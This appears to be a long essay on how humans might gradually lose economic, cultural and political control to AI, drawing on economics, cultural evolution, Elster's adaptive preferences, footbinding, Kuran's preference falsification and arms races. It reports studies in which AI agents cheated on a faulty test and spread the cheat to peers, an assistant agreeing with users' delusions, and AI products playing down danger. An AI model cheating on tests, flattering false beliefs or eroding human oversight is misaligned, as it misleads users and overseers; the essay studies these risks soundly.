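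People who earn the same return as a company can still fall behind it, because they spend part of what they earn. If all wealth earned 15% and people consumed two thirds of their return, their wealth would grow by 5% while a company that reinvested everything grew by 15%. The people who kept up would be those who consumed the smallest part of their income, mostly the very rich. Everyone else's share of wealth would gradually shrink as they spent money on what they wanted.

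### Can people keep control by owning the machines?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the best case that ownership would protect at least some people's influence. People would lose their wages but still own the capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, their makers can copy them cheaply until competition drives wages down to the cost of running them, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI wages heavily, though *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) finds that automation in the EU shifts income towards capital, which governments there tax more lightly than work.

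Davidson also doubts that competition favours AI systems that own themselves, because a person can compete just as hard by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it. He expects economic power to become much more concentrated, but doubts that everyone, including heads of government and the chiefs of AI companies, would lose it unless the AI systems failed to serve their owners' interests.

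Beren Millidge had argued the opposite in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and controlled the political system. The aristocracy lost its dominance within one or two centuries, even though it had seemed ideally placed to own the factories too. Much of the growth came from new kinds of business, whose founders often began with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landowners could not buy a share of everything, because the most profitable companies did not yet exist or did not need their money.

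The comparison with aristocrats shows that owning an old form of capital does not guarantee owning the next. It is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole, because the aristocrats lost to other people. A reply to *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* also points out that aristocrats were never a single class with one interest. A landowner with coal under his fields could profit greatly from industry.

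Millidge adds that owners can't keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all of its new value, since even a 1% loss compounds. This is true, but how fast their share shrinks depends on the size of the loss. If all wealth earns 10% a year and people lose 1% of what their capital earns to AI systems, their share takes about 760 years to halve. If they lose half of those earnings, it takes about 15 years. Millidge thinks that established owners capture less than half of new value today, but he gives no measurement, and at present the rest goes to other people.

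People could lose a large part of their share of wealth if they cannot access some investments. Kulveit and Duvenaud doubt that ordinary savers could hold a share of everything during a rapid change in technology. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, also consider whether large investors will have a lasting advantage because only they can invest in private companies. Small savers can invest once a company sells shares to the public, but its fastest growth may be over by then. However, these barriers mainly favour rich people over poor ones. They would help AI systems overtake humanity only if some AI systems could invest where hardly any person could.

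Property can also be insecure, because a share in a company is worth something only while a government enforces the owner's claim. Davidson replies that property already depends entirely on the state, so a switch from wages to capital income would change little. Duvenaud answers that losing property would then be worse, because someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, while someone with no other income might. This is convincing for people with modest savings, who would also have lost the ability to strike. Large owners have more ways to defend their property, and Trammell and Ho describe how they might defend the legal system too. Each rich taxpayer pays partly because the others support a legal system that would punish cheating. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but only while the owners keep cooperating.

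Even secure ownership may give people little control. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and a shareholder with a small stake in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge expects this gap in knowledge to widen when AI systems run companies faster than people can follow. People might then lose practical control long before AI-controlled wealth exceeded theirs. Kulveit compares this to the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the king's name although he has almost no say over how much it collects or what happens to the money.

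That comparison leaves out how the kings lost their power. Charles I fought a civil war with Parliament before it had him executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew the danger of resisting. Unlike the kings, shareholders could use their own AI advisers to inspect the accounts of an AI-run company that is too complicated for them and recommend whom to dismiss. This works only if the advisers are loyal and about as capable as the managers, and if the law lets shareholders act on the advice. A good test of whether their ownership is real would be whether a profitable AI-run company complied when a majority of shareholders ordered it to stop expanding and pay out its earnings.

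Davidson's argument is strong against the claim that every human being would lose economic influence, but it applies much less to people who own almost nothing. The poorer half of American households hold less than 3% of household wealth, so even excellent investment advice would leave them with very little. If AI replaced nearly all work, the economy could stop responding to most of them even if every owner kept full control of their assets. They would depend on money from governments or from the owners.

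Davidson also sketches how the owners themselves might lose control. In his scenario, people gradually come to think it fine for AI systems to use resources for their own purposes, even worthless ones. They prefer AI products that play down the danger, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. A minority keeps investing carefully, but it shrinks as this attitude spreads. The owners could still take back control, but they no longer want to. Davidson finds this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though he still considers it much less likely than extreme power concentration.

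## Cultures that shape what people want

Davidson's scenario depends on a large change in what owners want. Such a change is possible because people learn much of what they want from one another, and now partly from machines. If people learned from their culture to want whatever the economy and the state already supplied, nobody would have a complaint.

### How much harm human carriers allowed

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a population of variants that people copy from one another. A variant can be a recipe, a belief, a song or a way of settling quarrels. Some variants spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others can spread even while harming those people, because they exploit a weakness in human psychology or because believers force them on everyone else.

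Every cultural variant has so far needed living people to carry it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited the harm variants could do. A variant that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, and people would not adopt a variant unless it offered them something, even if only a feeling.

Despite this limit, a culture can do catastrophic harm before it collapses. In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a fifteen-year-old Xhosa girl in southern Africa, reported that ancestral spirits had told her people to destroy their crops and kill their cattle. In return, the dead would rise and the spirits would sweep the European settlers into the sea. The Xhosa were losing land to those settlers, and disease was already killing their herds. Most people obeyed, and when the promised day passed, believers blamed the minority who had refused. The movement collapsed within two years, as the argument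 predicts, but by early 1858 the Xhosa had killed more than 400,000 cattle and about 40,000 people had starved.

Slower harm can last much longer, as footbinding did for centuries. The limit depends on whether whole communities survive, so a practice can injure half of a community's members indefinitely if the community can still compete with its neighbours.

A variant can even spread because of the harm it does. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modelled remedies that people copy from the sick. In the simplest version, each user of a remedy passes it on to this many others, on average:

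converts = conversion rate / (recovery rate + abandonment rate + death rate)

A remedy that works shortens the illness, so other people have less time to see it used and copy it. But people give up sooner on a remedy that doesn't work, so which remedy spreads better depends on which effect is larger. Suppose nobody dies and each user converts others at a rate of 12 a year while sick. Users of a useless remedy recover at a rate of 6 a year, which means an average illness of two months, and give up at a rate of 2 a year, so each makes 12 / (6 + 2) = 1.5 converts on average. Users of an effective remedy recover at a rate of 12 a year and give up at a rate of 0.5, so each makes only 12 / (12 + 0.5) = 0.96. The useless remedy therefore spreads while the effective one dies out. If users gave up on both remedies five times as readily, the effective one would make more converts per user, 0.83 compared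 with 0.75.

Tanaka and colleagues found that effective remedies also spread better when people keep using them publicly after they recover, or when the illness keeps coming back. Medicine may also be unusual, since *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* calls the spread of poor treatments an anomaly because what people learn from their culture in other areas is generally reliable. The old safeguard therefore seems to have excluded only variants that destroyed their communities fairly quickly.

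### Norms that machines pass on

AI systems can now produce cultural variants and pass them on, so an ideology that killed its human followers could outlive them. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, takes on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did much of the spreading in this case, because they found Sydney entertaining.

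Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a norm that spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade, but they were free to submit honest code that failed or to report the fault. The study included 17 experiments and a total of 20,111 agents.

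Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was only 12% by then.

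These experiments show that a norm can spread among machines without any person approving of it, but they give much less reason to think that it would last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a smaller experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. But fresh agents that took over with only the earlier agents' notes cheated 39% of the time. Some models did not adopt the habit. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An ideology that depended on AI carriers would need models that pass it on and a way to persist when those models are replaced, such as inclusion in their successors' training data.

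### When people want what they get

The philosopher Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He called this an adaptive preference. The fox's taste changes to fit what is available, without the fox being aware of it. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised, and from learning. Someone who moves to a city and comes to prefer it may have discovered what cities offer, or may just have got used to living there. If it is only habit, moving back to the country should reverse the preference.

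Elster criticized the idea that a society is doing well if people's wants are satisfied. A government can satisfy a larger share of people's wants by supplying more or by getting people to want less.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a government that shapes what its people want. The World State breeds people for their jobs, repeats slogans to children in their sleep and hands out a drug for any remaining unhappiness. One of its rulers explains that people get what they want and never want what they can't get. The few who object go to live on remote islands.

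Huxley's state is unresponsive by the usual definition, since citizens who came to want something else would be sent away and nothing would change. A milder government is harder to classify. Suppose it would obey any majority, but it runs every school and news service so skilfully that the majority never changes its mind. Its responsiveness is still 1, because people would get something else if they wanted it, and the definition leaves out where their preferences come from.

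The usual statistics would be misleading as well. If ten provinces spent different amounts on sport, and schools in each taught children to approve of the local amount, preferences would match policy in every province. A line fitted to policy against preferences would have a slope of 1, the same as under perfect democracy, but the influence would run entirely from policy to preferences.

### Telling a person's own wishes from implanted ones

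Discounting preferences that were formed improperly requires a prior view of which influences are legitimate. This test would rule out the slogans that Huxley's characters learn in their sleep. But parents also teach small children to be kind before the children can judge the lesson, and few people would discount kindness for that reason. Elster's distinction doesn't settle which influences are legitimate, because some unconscious adaptation is healthy, as when a person stops longing to fly like a bird. Cultures also disagree about which influences are legitimate. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies.

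Another test is whether a preference survives when people have full information. This works well against propaganda that relies on false claims. If voters support a war because they believe in an attack that never took place, the truth may change their minds. But the test works badly when conditioning has changed what people care about. One of Huxley's citizens could read a complete account of the sleep-teaching and still believe it was good for everyone. The test is also hard to carry out when the system under suspicion supplies the information.

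A third approach is to ask whether people could have come to want something else. In Elster's version, if someone wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, then necessity did not shape the want. The fox does not meet this condition, because he could not reach the grapes. But advertising or schooling can produce a preference while every alternative stays legally open. Harmless attachments can also fail the general test, since many parents could not have come to want their children to suffer. And almost anyone could have wanted almost anything after a different enough upbringing, so the answer depends on how different an upbringing we consider.

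None of these tests can prove that one person's preference is authentic, but a society can be judged by whether its people still change their minds for reasons the system did not supply, such as travel, foreign books, private friendships or their own experience. If some young people lived under another arrangement for a few years and nearly all freely chose to return, the contentment at home would be more credible. This evidence would also be imperfect, because they would leave with the tastes they grew up with. If a government refused to let anyone go, outsiders would have good reason to be suspicious.

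### AI systems and their users' views

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team counted people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they had false beliefs, made value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or acted against their own values. The researchers defined values as lasting principles, not passing wishes.

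A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, such as a user handing moral decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was a risk of distorted beliefs, often because the AI agreed with a user's delusion. Milder risks were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

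Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some of them had sent a message the AI wrote and later regretted it, and a typical remark was "it wasn't me". They found no case in which a user's value judgements had been distorted.

That last result is only slightly reassuring, because regret was one of the study's main signs of harm. A person regrets a message because they still hold their old values, which it went against. Someone whose values had really changed would be content, and the method would miss them. The study also covers single conversations, while a change of values might take years.

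Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations with at least a moderate risk. An AI model trained on such ratings could therefore learn to make people more dependent, with their approval. But the ratings come only from people who chose to give feedback, some of whom may sincerely like to defer to an adviser.

Users also influence the models, since developers train new versions partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop can entrench a false belief. In its formal model, one AI and many people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person relies on private observations and on the AI's estimate, which is based on what the people believe. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own opinions again when the AI repeats them.

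If there are n people, the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, false beliefs become permanent when

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21. Each time opinions travel to the AI and back, the echoed confidence grows by 21%, so after 50 round trips it is nearly 14,000 times as large. New observations add only a constant amount of evidence each round, so they soon have almost no influence, and early errors stay in the shared belief. If both weights are 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the echoed confidence fades.

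This low threshold depends on the assumption that people never notice the echo or reduce their trust. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually trust each voice less in a larger group, and that fact-checking works against the loop. The model also assumes there is a true answer, which many preferences don't have, so the result applies to them only by analogy.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop by having 100 agents, all run by a small language model, discuss four topics from an online debating forum. Over 200 rounds, the agents' widely varied opinions converged near one extreme. The agents received no evidence from outside the loop, so little could reverse this, and language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

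Their data on real users came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety declined over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. But when Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant decline. They call the evidence early-stage and don't know what caused the drops. A fall in variety over a few months also doesn't show that the change is permanent.

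### Rulers who choose public opinion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that shapes opinion on purpose, whereas nobody intends the outcome in Qiu and colleagues' model. The elite needs majority support for one of two policies, and which one it will want next depends on random events. It can change people's minds, but changing many at once is much harder than changing a few.

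When an elite with no rivals intervenes in public opinion, it always moves opinion towards an even split rather than agreement, and then keeps it evenly split. The elite can tip an evenly split population either way with almost no effort, but a population that is 90% in favour of one policy is hard to turn around if the elite later needs the other. Easier persuasion, which Kunievsky expects from AI, speeds up the move towards an even split.

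In Kunievsky's model the public stays divided, whereas Huxley's rulers want everyone to agree. Every policy that passes has majority support, but the elite decides which majority forms. Someone who compared polls with laws would conclude that the government followed its voters closely. This is still power concentration, because the elite's wishes determine the outcome.

When two opposed elites take turns in power, each has a reason to push opinion so far that reversing it would cost the other more than it would gain. Suppose that winning a policy is worth 1 to an elite and that moving a share x of the public costs kx². If k is 25, an elite will move at most 20% of the public, so a majority of 70% is safe from a rival. If persuasion costs fall and k drops to 4, only unanimity is safe, and below 4 even unanimity can be reversed. In Kunievsky's simulations, opinion can stay lopsided when persuasion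 costs are high, but it returns to an even split when they are low.

The model is theoretical, with no data on whether rulers behave this way. Its citizens are passive, so nobody organises, resents the manipulation or hears another side while a rival is out of power. Kunievsky leaves the rulers' motives open, so they could even be benevolent. The model mainly shows that easy persuasion need not produce the uniform, contented public people usually imagine.

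### Whether money keeps control of culture

Davidson accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that culture will lose its old limit once human work is no longer needed. He still expects people to keep control of culture if they stay much richer than AI systems. AI may produce most films, news and paid companionship, but people will decide which to pay for. Some will fall for products that exploit them, but they will visibly do badly and lose status, and the next generation will instead copy people who chose what helped them flourish. He adds that this argument is not conclusive.

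Kulveit replied that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore strongly influences what consumers want. In his example, people in India and Pakistan run anonymous accounts that post about right-wing American politics, mostly for the income. He thinks they influence what Elon Musk believes, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as they are.

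Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, so they will still control how that culture influences their preferences. Duvenaud doubted that ownership would help, because people already produce clickbait for money. The owners of a company that makes addictive content may each dislike what the content does to the public but still want their dividends.

Another participant in the debate made a better counter-argument, pointing out that Louis XVI's courtiers read Voltaire, although he mocked people like them, because very few writers were as witty and hardly any of those took the court's side. With advanced AI, witty writing would be easy to produce. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of all content, they might make theirs about as entertaining as the rest, and people who liked its message better would choose it.

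This is a good reason to doubt that the side with more money or more machines must win. But it assumes that extra spending has little effect once content is very engaging, which nobody has shown, and that people can find the content they would prefer. It also assumes that the audience still wants to run its own affairs. That may be true of adults who grew up before the change, but their grandchildren will have learned their tastes from whatever culture surrounds them.

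The same problem limits Davidson's argument about copying the people who flourish, which works only if the harm is visible. Others can see the harm when a man neglects his job for an AI companion. In a society where nobody needs a job, a man just as absorbed in his companion may look as happy as his neighbours, and the high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found suggest that he would recommend the product. Davidson is more convincing about cultures that would kill people, since most customers want to live and would buy from someone else. Customers would have much less reason to reject a culture that kept them safe, comfortable and uninterested in how the world was run.

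## Bad arrangements that nobody can leave alone

Even when people know exactly what they want, an arrangement that almost everyone dislikes can last for centuries if the first people to abandon it end up worse off than those who carry on.

In a coordination trap, people would change if they expected enough others to. The restaurant owners who bribe their health inspector are in one, because once they all refuse, none of them has a reason to start paying again. In a competitive trap, each person gains by carrying on even if everybody else stops.

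*Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, illustrates a competitive trap with a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but every farm that releases its waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. An owner who then switches the filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra pollution, and so earns $999. If all the owners do the same, they earn nothing. Even if they understand this and promise one another to keep their filters on, each still gains $299 a month by breaking the promise.

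A coordination trap can end within weeks, since people only have to learn that others will switch too, but a competitive trap lasts until something makes continuing less profitable. A fine for every farm without a filter would be one example.

### Footbinding

For about a thousand years, many Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet, usually starting when the girls were six to eight. They bent the four smaller toes under, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot in a tight bandage until it was about four inches long. The pain lasted for years, most of the women could barely walk, and by one estimate about one girl in ten died. Some parents thought the custom useless but followed it because they feared that nobody respectable would marry a daughter with natural feet.

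*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains footbinding as a convention of the marriage market. Mackie thinks it took hold at the imperial court, where rulers with thousands of consorts wanted to keep them from other men. Each class then copied the one above it, hoping to marry its daughters upwards. An ordinary man with one wife gained nothing from footbinding and would have been better off with a wife who could walk and work. But once men believed that a respectable woman had bound feet, and parents knew that men believed it, any family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughters unmarried.

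Mackie draws this as a diagram, and some invented numbers show how it works. Let x be the share of other families that have stopped binding. A daughter's prospects are then worth:

With bound feet: 4x

With natural feet: 10x − 2

If every other family binds, x is 0. Binding is then worth 0 and natural feet −2, so no family stops binding. If no other family binds, x is 1. Natural feet are then worth 8 and binding 4, so no family starts. Both customs are stable, although every family would prefer the one without binding.

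The two choices are equally good when a third of families have stopped binding. Beyond this tipping point, the rest do better by stopping too. But a smaller group can stop together without losing anything. If 20% of families do so, natural feet are worth 10 × 0.2 − 2 = 0 to each of them, the same as they had before. Suppose these families then persuade the public that binding is harmful, which lowers the value of bound feet by half a point and raises that of natural feet by the same amount. The tipping point falls to about 17%. Since 20% have already stopped, the other families follow.

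Missionaries in China founded the first society against footbinding in 1874. Its members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons was essential because it provided husbands for the unbound daughters. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also told people that no other country bound girls' feet, which many parents who had never seen an alternative did not know.

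Mackie's diagram suggests that members are tempted to break the pledge until the tipping point, although he writes that any temptation disappears once the group is big enough to escape without loss. With 20% of families in the group, a member who secretly bound a daughter's feet would get 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 instead of 0. The pledge probably held because it was public, so a family that broke it lost its honour.

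Laws alone had achieved little. The Manchu emperors banned footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847, but both bans failed. Parents who obeyed would still have had trouble finding a husband for a daughter with unbound feet. The republican government's ban in 1912 worked in many places, but by then elite opinion had already turned against the practice.

In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of foot-binding was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must describe successive groups of girls, since many women with bound feet were still alive in 1919. The practice declined slowly at first and then ended within twenty years, as one would expect if the area had passed a tipping point.

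But a change in the economy could have produced the same pattern. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), by the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, draws on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women in rural China. It concludes that binding kept young girls sitting still at work such as spinning and weaving, which many families needed for income, and that mothers stopped binding when factories made this handwork worthless. If this is right, many of these parents were not trapped, because each family profited from binding independently of the others and could stop when the profit ended.

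Mackie had criticized earlier economic theories because people elsewhere lived in similar conditions without crippling their daughters. A marriage convention explains this difference better, but the textile explanation accounts more easily for the end of binding in villages that reformers hardly reached. Both could be partly right. Once factory cloth was cheap, families would have lost less by leaving their daughters' feet unbound, so fewer families would have had to stop binding before the rest followed. The end of footbinding is therefore strong evidence that a thousand-year-old practice can disappear within a generation, but weaker evidence that pledges were the cause.

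Mackie also predicted that pledges would help to end infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting in north-east Africa. In 1998, he learned that villages in Senegal had invented a similar pledge against genital cutting without knowing of his theory, and that the idea was spreading. Later evidence from Sudan is less favourable. If a marriage convention held the practice in place, nearly all families in a community would cut their daughters or hardly any would. In 2015, Charles Efferson and colleagues found that rates in Sudanese communities were spread across the whole range between these extremes. Families there seemed to differ in their own beliefs about cutting, so a pledge by some might not lead the others to stop.

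### Hidden preferences in Eastern Europe

Chinese parents could at least see what their neighbours did and talk about it. Under the communist governments of Eastern Europe, people had good reason to hide what they thought, so nobody knew how many others wanted change.

In *The Power of the Powerless*, the Czech playwright and dissident Václav Havel (1978) gives the best-known description of this pretence. A greengrocer puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" among the onions and carrots in his window. He has hardly thought about the workers of the world. Head office sent the sign with the vegetables, every shop has one, and he could get into trouble for not displaying it. The sign shows his superiors that he is obedient and gives informers nothing to report.

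Customers barely notice the greengrocer's sign, but *The Power of the Powerless* describes how thousands of such signs form a "panorama" that shows people what everyone else is doing and what they must do too. The greengrocer is afraid of the system, and by displaying the sign he unintentionally helps to frighten the shopkeeper next door.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) formally models such pretence. In the model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. Supporting a side brings more rewards when more people support it, but pretending to hold a view is psychologically uncomfortable. People's hopes for the country do not affect the choice, because one person's support makes almost no difference to who governs.

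Let S be the share of people who openly support the opposition, and let x be how much a person privately prefers it, both between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, the model could look like this:

Value of supporting the opposition = 10S + 6x

Value of supporting the government = 10(1 − S) + 6(1 − x)

A person changes sides when S, the share of the public that openly opposes the government, rises above 0.8 − 0.6x, where x is how strongly that person rejects the government. This threshold is 20% for someone who completely rejects the government (x = 1) and 80% for someone who completely supports it (x = 0). Even if every citizen rejected the government, it would be safe as long as none had spoken up, because nobody would be willing to go first.

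In practice a few people will protest alone. Kuran gives an example of ten people who each join a protest once a certain percentage of the group is protesting:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The person whose threshold is 0% protests alone, which makes 10% of the group. Everyone else needs at least 20%, so nobody joins. Now suppose the second person has a bad day at a government office and their threshold drops from 20% to 10%. They join, which makes 20%. The third person joins at 20%, the fourth at 30%, and so on until nine people are protesting. The tenth stays home because their threshold is 100% and the other nine make up only 90%.

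The average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46, so even an excellent survey of discontent would have given little warning. A much angrier group could also stay quiet. If one person had a threshold of 0 and the other nine had thresholds of 20, the average would be 18, and still only one person would protest. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) solves the model for a group with a single instigator and also finds that protest dies out at the start when too few people have low thresholds.

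In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the revolutions of 1989. He argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Even well-informed people misjudged the earlier revolutions he discusses. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately told associates that the Shah of Iran would probably survive the unrest, but the Shah fled the following January.

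Protests can also reveal how many people are unhappy. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes the political economist Susanne Lohmann's study of the demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, from 1989 to 1991. In her account, a small protest that is larger than people expected can show that opposition is very strong, and the next protest may then be far larger. About 70,000 people marched on October 9, 1989, and within a month the crowds grew to several hundred thousand.

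The historian Stephen Kotkin gives the crowds less credit, arguing that, except in Poland, the communist establishment brought itself down. He calls East Germany "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books considered this badly overstated. Kotkin's comparison also fits Kuran's theory better than he may have intended, since people in a bank run withdraw their money partly because they see others doing it.

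A more serious difficulty is that force, along with mutual ignorance, probably held the system in place. Soviet tanks had crushed earlier uprisings in the region, but by 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was unwilling to send them again. People's thresholds probably fell because protest had become less dangerous. The theory is also hard to test, since nobody can observe thresholds before a revolt and almost any surprising revolution fits it afterwards.

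Alexander imagines an extreme version in which tradition requires all citizens to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to kill anyone who refuses, criticises the rule or fails to enforce it. Everyone obeys the rule despite hating it. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that somebody would eventually complain to their family over dinner. The family would not kill them, and the complaint would spread from one trusted group to the next until nobody obeyed.

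Many forbidden opinions have survived this way, which is a good reason to doubt that ignorance alone could keep a society stuck forever. But this depends on private conversation. If a device in every kitchen reported what it heard, the first complaint might never reach a second family. In Kuran's example, a government that silenced the one person with a threshold of 0 would face no protest at all, even if a small change would otherwise have started one.

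### Arms races

Two countries that would both prefer to spend less on weapons can end up in a competitive trap. In the following example, higher numbers are better for the country concerned.

| | B builds few weapons | B builds many weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds few weapons** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A builds many weapons** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

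If B builds few weapons, A does better by building many, because dominating B is worth 4 and peace between equals is worth 3. If B builds many, A still does better by building many, because it gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get from being dominated. B faces the same choice, so both countries build many weapons and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both built few.

Telling the countries about each other's wishes would not help. Even if A were certain that B was about to disarm, A would still gain by arming. But a penalty of more than 1 for building many weapons would change both countries' choices, provided somebody could detect the weapons and impose the penalty.

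Countries can also restrain themselves because they will meet again. Suppose each builds few weapons for as long as the other does, and builds many forever once the other has cheated. Cheating brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, while restraint brings 3 each time. If δ is the chance that each round leads to another, restraint is at least as good when:

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least one third, so a modest chance of future dealings can be enough. Nintil stresses that most real conflicts repeat and that sensible people usually learn to cooperate in them. Restraint is harder to sustain when one side expects to win so decisively that there will be no next round. Some people expect the first country to build very advanced AI to win this decisively.

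The result depends on the payoffs, which nobody knows exactly. If dominating B were worth only 2 to A, perhaps because A prefers a peaceful neighbour to a frightened one, A would build few weapons whenever it trusted B to do the same. If this were also true of B, they would be in a coordination trap, and inspections and reassurance might be enough to end it. Diplomats who mistake one kind of trap for the other will either trust a rival that plans to cheat or keep arming against one that was willing to stop.

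### Selection against human involvement

Competition can also produce a result that nobody chose. Alexander describes rats on an island that has run out of spare food. Some give up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly more of their young survive. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any group that takes it up again dies out.

The same reasoning applies to companies and governments, which Kulveit and colleagues argue fall behind their rivals if they keep people in charge. Eventually, people would make decisions only where their involvement created no competitive disadvantage or where somebody protected their role.

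The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more distant version in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a population of uploaded and artificial minds in which some enjoyed art, humour and leisure while others spent everything on surviving and copying themselves. If leisure no longer helped minds compete, those that valued it would gradually become rarer. Minds could also hand over one ability after another to specialised programs until no conscious being remained. This could happen even if every step was voluntary and nobody wanted the result. Bostrom thought that only global coordination, such as through a world government, could reliably prevent it.

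The weak point is the claim that human involvement always costs more than it brings in. A person who reviews decisions may catch expensive mistakes, and customers or courts may insist on having one. Companies would then keep people in charge because it was profitable. Judging by chess, this advantage may not last. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone, but today the person adds little or nothing.

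Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, accepts that people will be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work once technology is advanced enough. He doesn't think this prevents them from directing the work, because one party can do a job while another decides what it is for. When a family hires a security guard for its children, the guard does the work, but the family's values direct it. Similarly, AI systems could do all the earning and fighting for people who only decide its purpose. This is close to Tom Davidson's point that an owner can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible.

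Carlsmith then asks whether good values would be a handicap even for people with perfectly loyal machines. He separates races that every participant would like to end from conflicts in which one side has no wish to stop. In his extreme case, a civilisation values only growth and would burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. Others can't negotiate a slowdown with it, because it doesn't regard the waste as a loss. In the arms race table, it would be like a country that got 5 when both sides built many weapons, and so had no reason to sign a treaty.

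More ordinary values could be a handicap too. Someone who refuses to lie or who must protect fragile human bodies has fewer options than a rival without these concerns. A rival that never asks whether its methods are cruel also saves time. Carlsmith admits that this argument is very abstract and that nobody knows how large such disadvantages would be. Democracies with market economies have done well against dictatorships over the past century, but he considers a hundred years too short to show which political systems win in the long run.

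### What can hold competition back

A binding agreement works if the parties can check that everyone is keeping it and punish anyone who breaks it. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Such agreements can end when one side believes the other is cheating. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

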